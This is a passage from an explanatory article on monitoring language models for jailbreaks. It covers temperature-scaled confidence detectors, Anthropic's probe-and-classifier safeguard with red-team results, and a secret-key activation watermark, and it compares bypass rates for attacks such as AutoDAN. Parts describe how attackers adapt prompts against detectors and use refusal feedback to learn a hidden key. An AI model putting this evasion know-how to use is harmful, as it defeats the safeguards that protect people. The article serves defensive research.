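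Two adjustments help distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before every prompt, which raises the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. They also divide all logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax, which changes how much the other tokens affect the top token's probability. In their example, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give the top token a probability of 73%, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give it 79%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 62% and 58%, so the order reverses.

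With both adjustments, the AUC was between 75% and 99% across six models and four groups of attacks, and it rose from 4.7% to 94% in the case where the simple version had failed. The whole test run took 396 seconds instead of 394. On a smaller Vicuna model, the AUC was 48%, no better than guessing, when the attacker knew both the detector and the model. The AUC was around 90% when the attacker had prepared the prompts on a different model.

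### A probe in front of Claude

Anthropic's system from January 2026 shows what a probe can do as part of a larger safeguard. It protects the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations for every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second language model, trained as a classifier, reads both the user's prompt and the answer so far. The final score is a weighted average:

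z = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

Combining a probe with an external classifier works well because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

The probe has to score an answer before the answer is finished, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe's prediction towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each training position in proportion to exp(z), so that positions the probe scores as harmless hardly count. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't cause a refusal. Both changes clearly improved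 the probe.

In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, the probe alone would raise about 550 false alarms per attack, and the full system about five. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system.

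Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the first system's 0.38%, which makes the improvement look larger than a comparison with later systems would. In the paper, a later version of the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, slightly less than the new system. The probe mainly reduced compute, to an eighth of what the system without it used.

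The evidence on security comes from people paid to break the system, who found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. A serious weakness was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate was 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the older two-stage system without a probe, but one case is too few to show a difference. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none nearly half the time.

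False refusals can lead a company to loosen its safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, a newer model, by about 85% to reduce false refusals.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. This is plausible when outsiders attack Claude, since they can't see its weights, but much less plausible for a model whose weights are public, as attacks on detectors for image classifiers have shown.

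### Hiding the direction behind a key

An attacker who has the model can train their own probe on it and search for prompts that the probe accepts. This probe will tend to resemble the provider's, because both find the direction in which the model already represents harm. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, 2026) try to remove this advantage by choosing a direction at random and training the model to represent harm along it. The direction serves as a watermark, a hidden signal that only the holder of a secret key can detect. Unlike the other detectors described here, this one changes the network.

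The provider proceeds as follows:

1. Use the secret key to generate a random direction, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations in the chosen layer.
2. Fine-tune the model on harmful and harmless responses so that its activations point along the secret direction when it writes something harmful, and the opposite way when it doesn't.
3. In use, calculate the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret direction for each token of the response, average the results with more weight on later tokens, and raise an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

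During fine-tuning, the loss for each token is

harmful response: D − λ · r · c

harmless response: D + λ · r · c

Here c is the cosine similarity with the secret direction, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. The term D measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and it keeps the model's behaviour close to the original. The factor r rises from 0 to 1, starting where the harmful content begins, because later parts of a harmful answer tend to be more explicit.

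The attacker may know all of this except the key. They can build their own watermarked copy, but a different key gives it a different direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. In 3,600 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√3,600, or 0.017. A prompt that keeps the activations away from the attacker's direction should therefore reveal little about the provider's direction.

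### Detection with and without the key

Aremu and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They compared the watermark with two published guard models, which read text, and with an ordinary activation probe trained on the same data and layers. The probe is the most useful comparison because it differs from the watermark mainly in having no secret key. The table gives bypass rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. The first three attacks use ready-made templates, and AutoDAN searches for prompts automatically.

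| Attack | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | Activation probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepInception | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Multilingual | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| AutoDAN, adapted to the detector | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

Against the adapted attack, the watermark caught 63% of harmful responses and the probe caught 7%. When the attacker and the provider used the same key, every selected prompt got through because the test was designed that way. When their keys differed, between 24% and 59% got through. This is good evidence that prompts prepared against one key often fail against another.

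But the last two rows are hard to reconcile. Attackers who know about the watermark can still run the ordinary version of AutoDAN, which got past it 68% of the time. On these figures, adapting to the watermark lowered the attack's success rate, so 68% is the fairer estimate of what an informed attacker could achieve. That is still lower than the probe's 93%, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

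The two rows may not be measured the same way. The row for ordinary attacks is based on prompts that drew a harmful response from the original model. If the watermarked model refused some of them, there was nothing harmful to detect, and the 68% could be too high. Counting the watermarked model's harmful responses in both tests would settle this.

If one response in 10,000 were harmful, the detector would raise about 160 false alarms for each attack it caught, even at a bypass rate of 37%.

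Aremu and colleagues also looked for prompts that got past four keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates did, and 6 of those 16 (38%) also got past a fifth key. That rate is almost the same as for prompts selected with a single key, which suggests that selecting with more keys doesn't help the attacker. With only 16 prompts, however, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%. Aremu and colleagues suspect that some responses produce a weak signal under any key. If so, a larger search for such responses might do better.

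### What the watermark costs

Fine-tuning took about four hours on one graphics card. In use, the detector adds only the similarity calculation, while a guard model has to process the whole response again. The watermarked model scored 2.2 percentage points lower than the original on a programming test and 1.7 points lower on school mathematics, but its scores hardly changed on two broader tests. The method also worked on a larger Qwen model and on models from two other developers, although Aremu and colleagues tested these only with attacks and harmful responses that were not adapted to the watermark.

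A provider can also use several secret directions to learn which rule a response broke. Aremu and colleagues taught a model private facts about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate direction. When the model disclosed someone's information, the direction with the strongest signal matched the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With thresholds set for one false alarm in 10,000, the detector caught about 80% of disclosures. That false-alarm rate is close to what is needed when attacks are rare, but recognising 20 memorised records is a much narrower task than recognising harm in general.

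All these results assume that the attacker never learns whether the detector raised an alarm. Anthropic's system stops a harmful answer as soon as it flags it, so the user learns that something triggered it. A watermark used this way would give attackers feedback on the real key, and Aremu and colleagues make no claim about how well it would resist attacks then. Their design suits a provider that records alarms silently and investigates after the attacker has received the answer.
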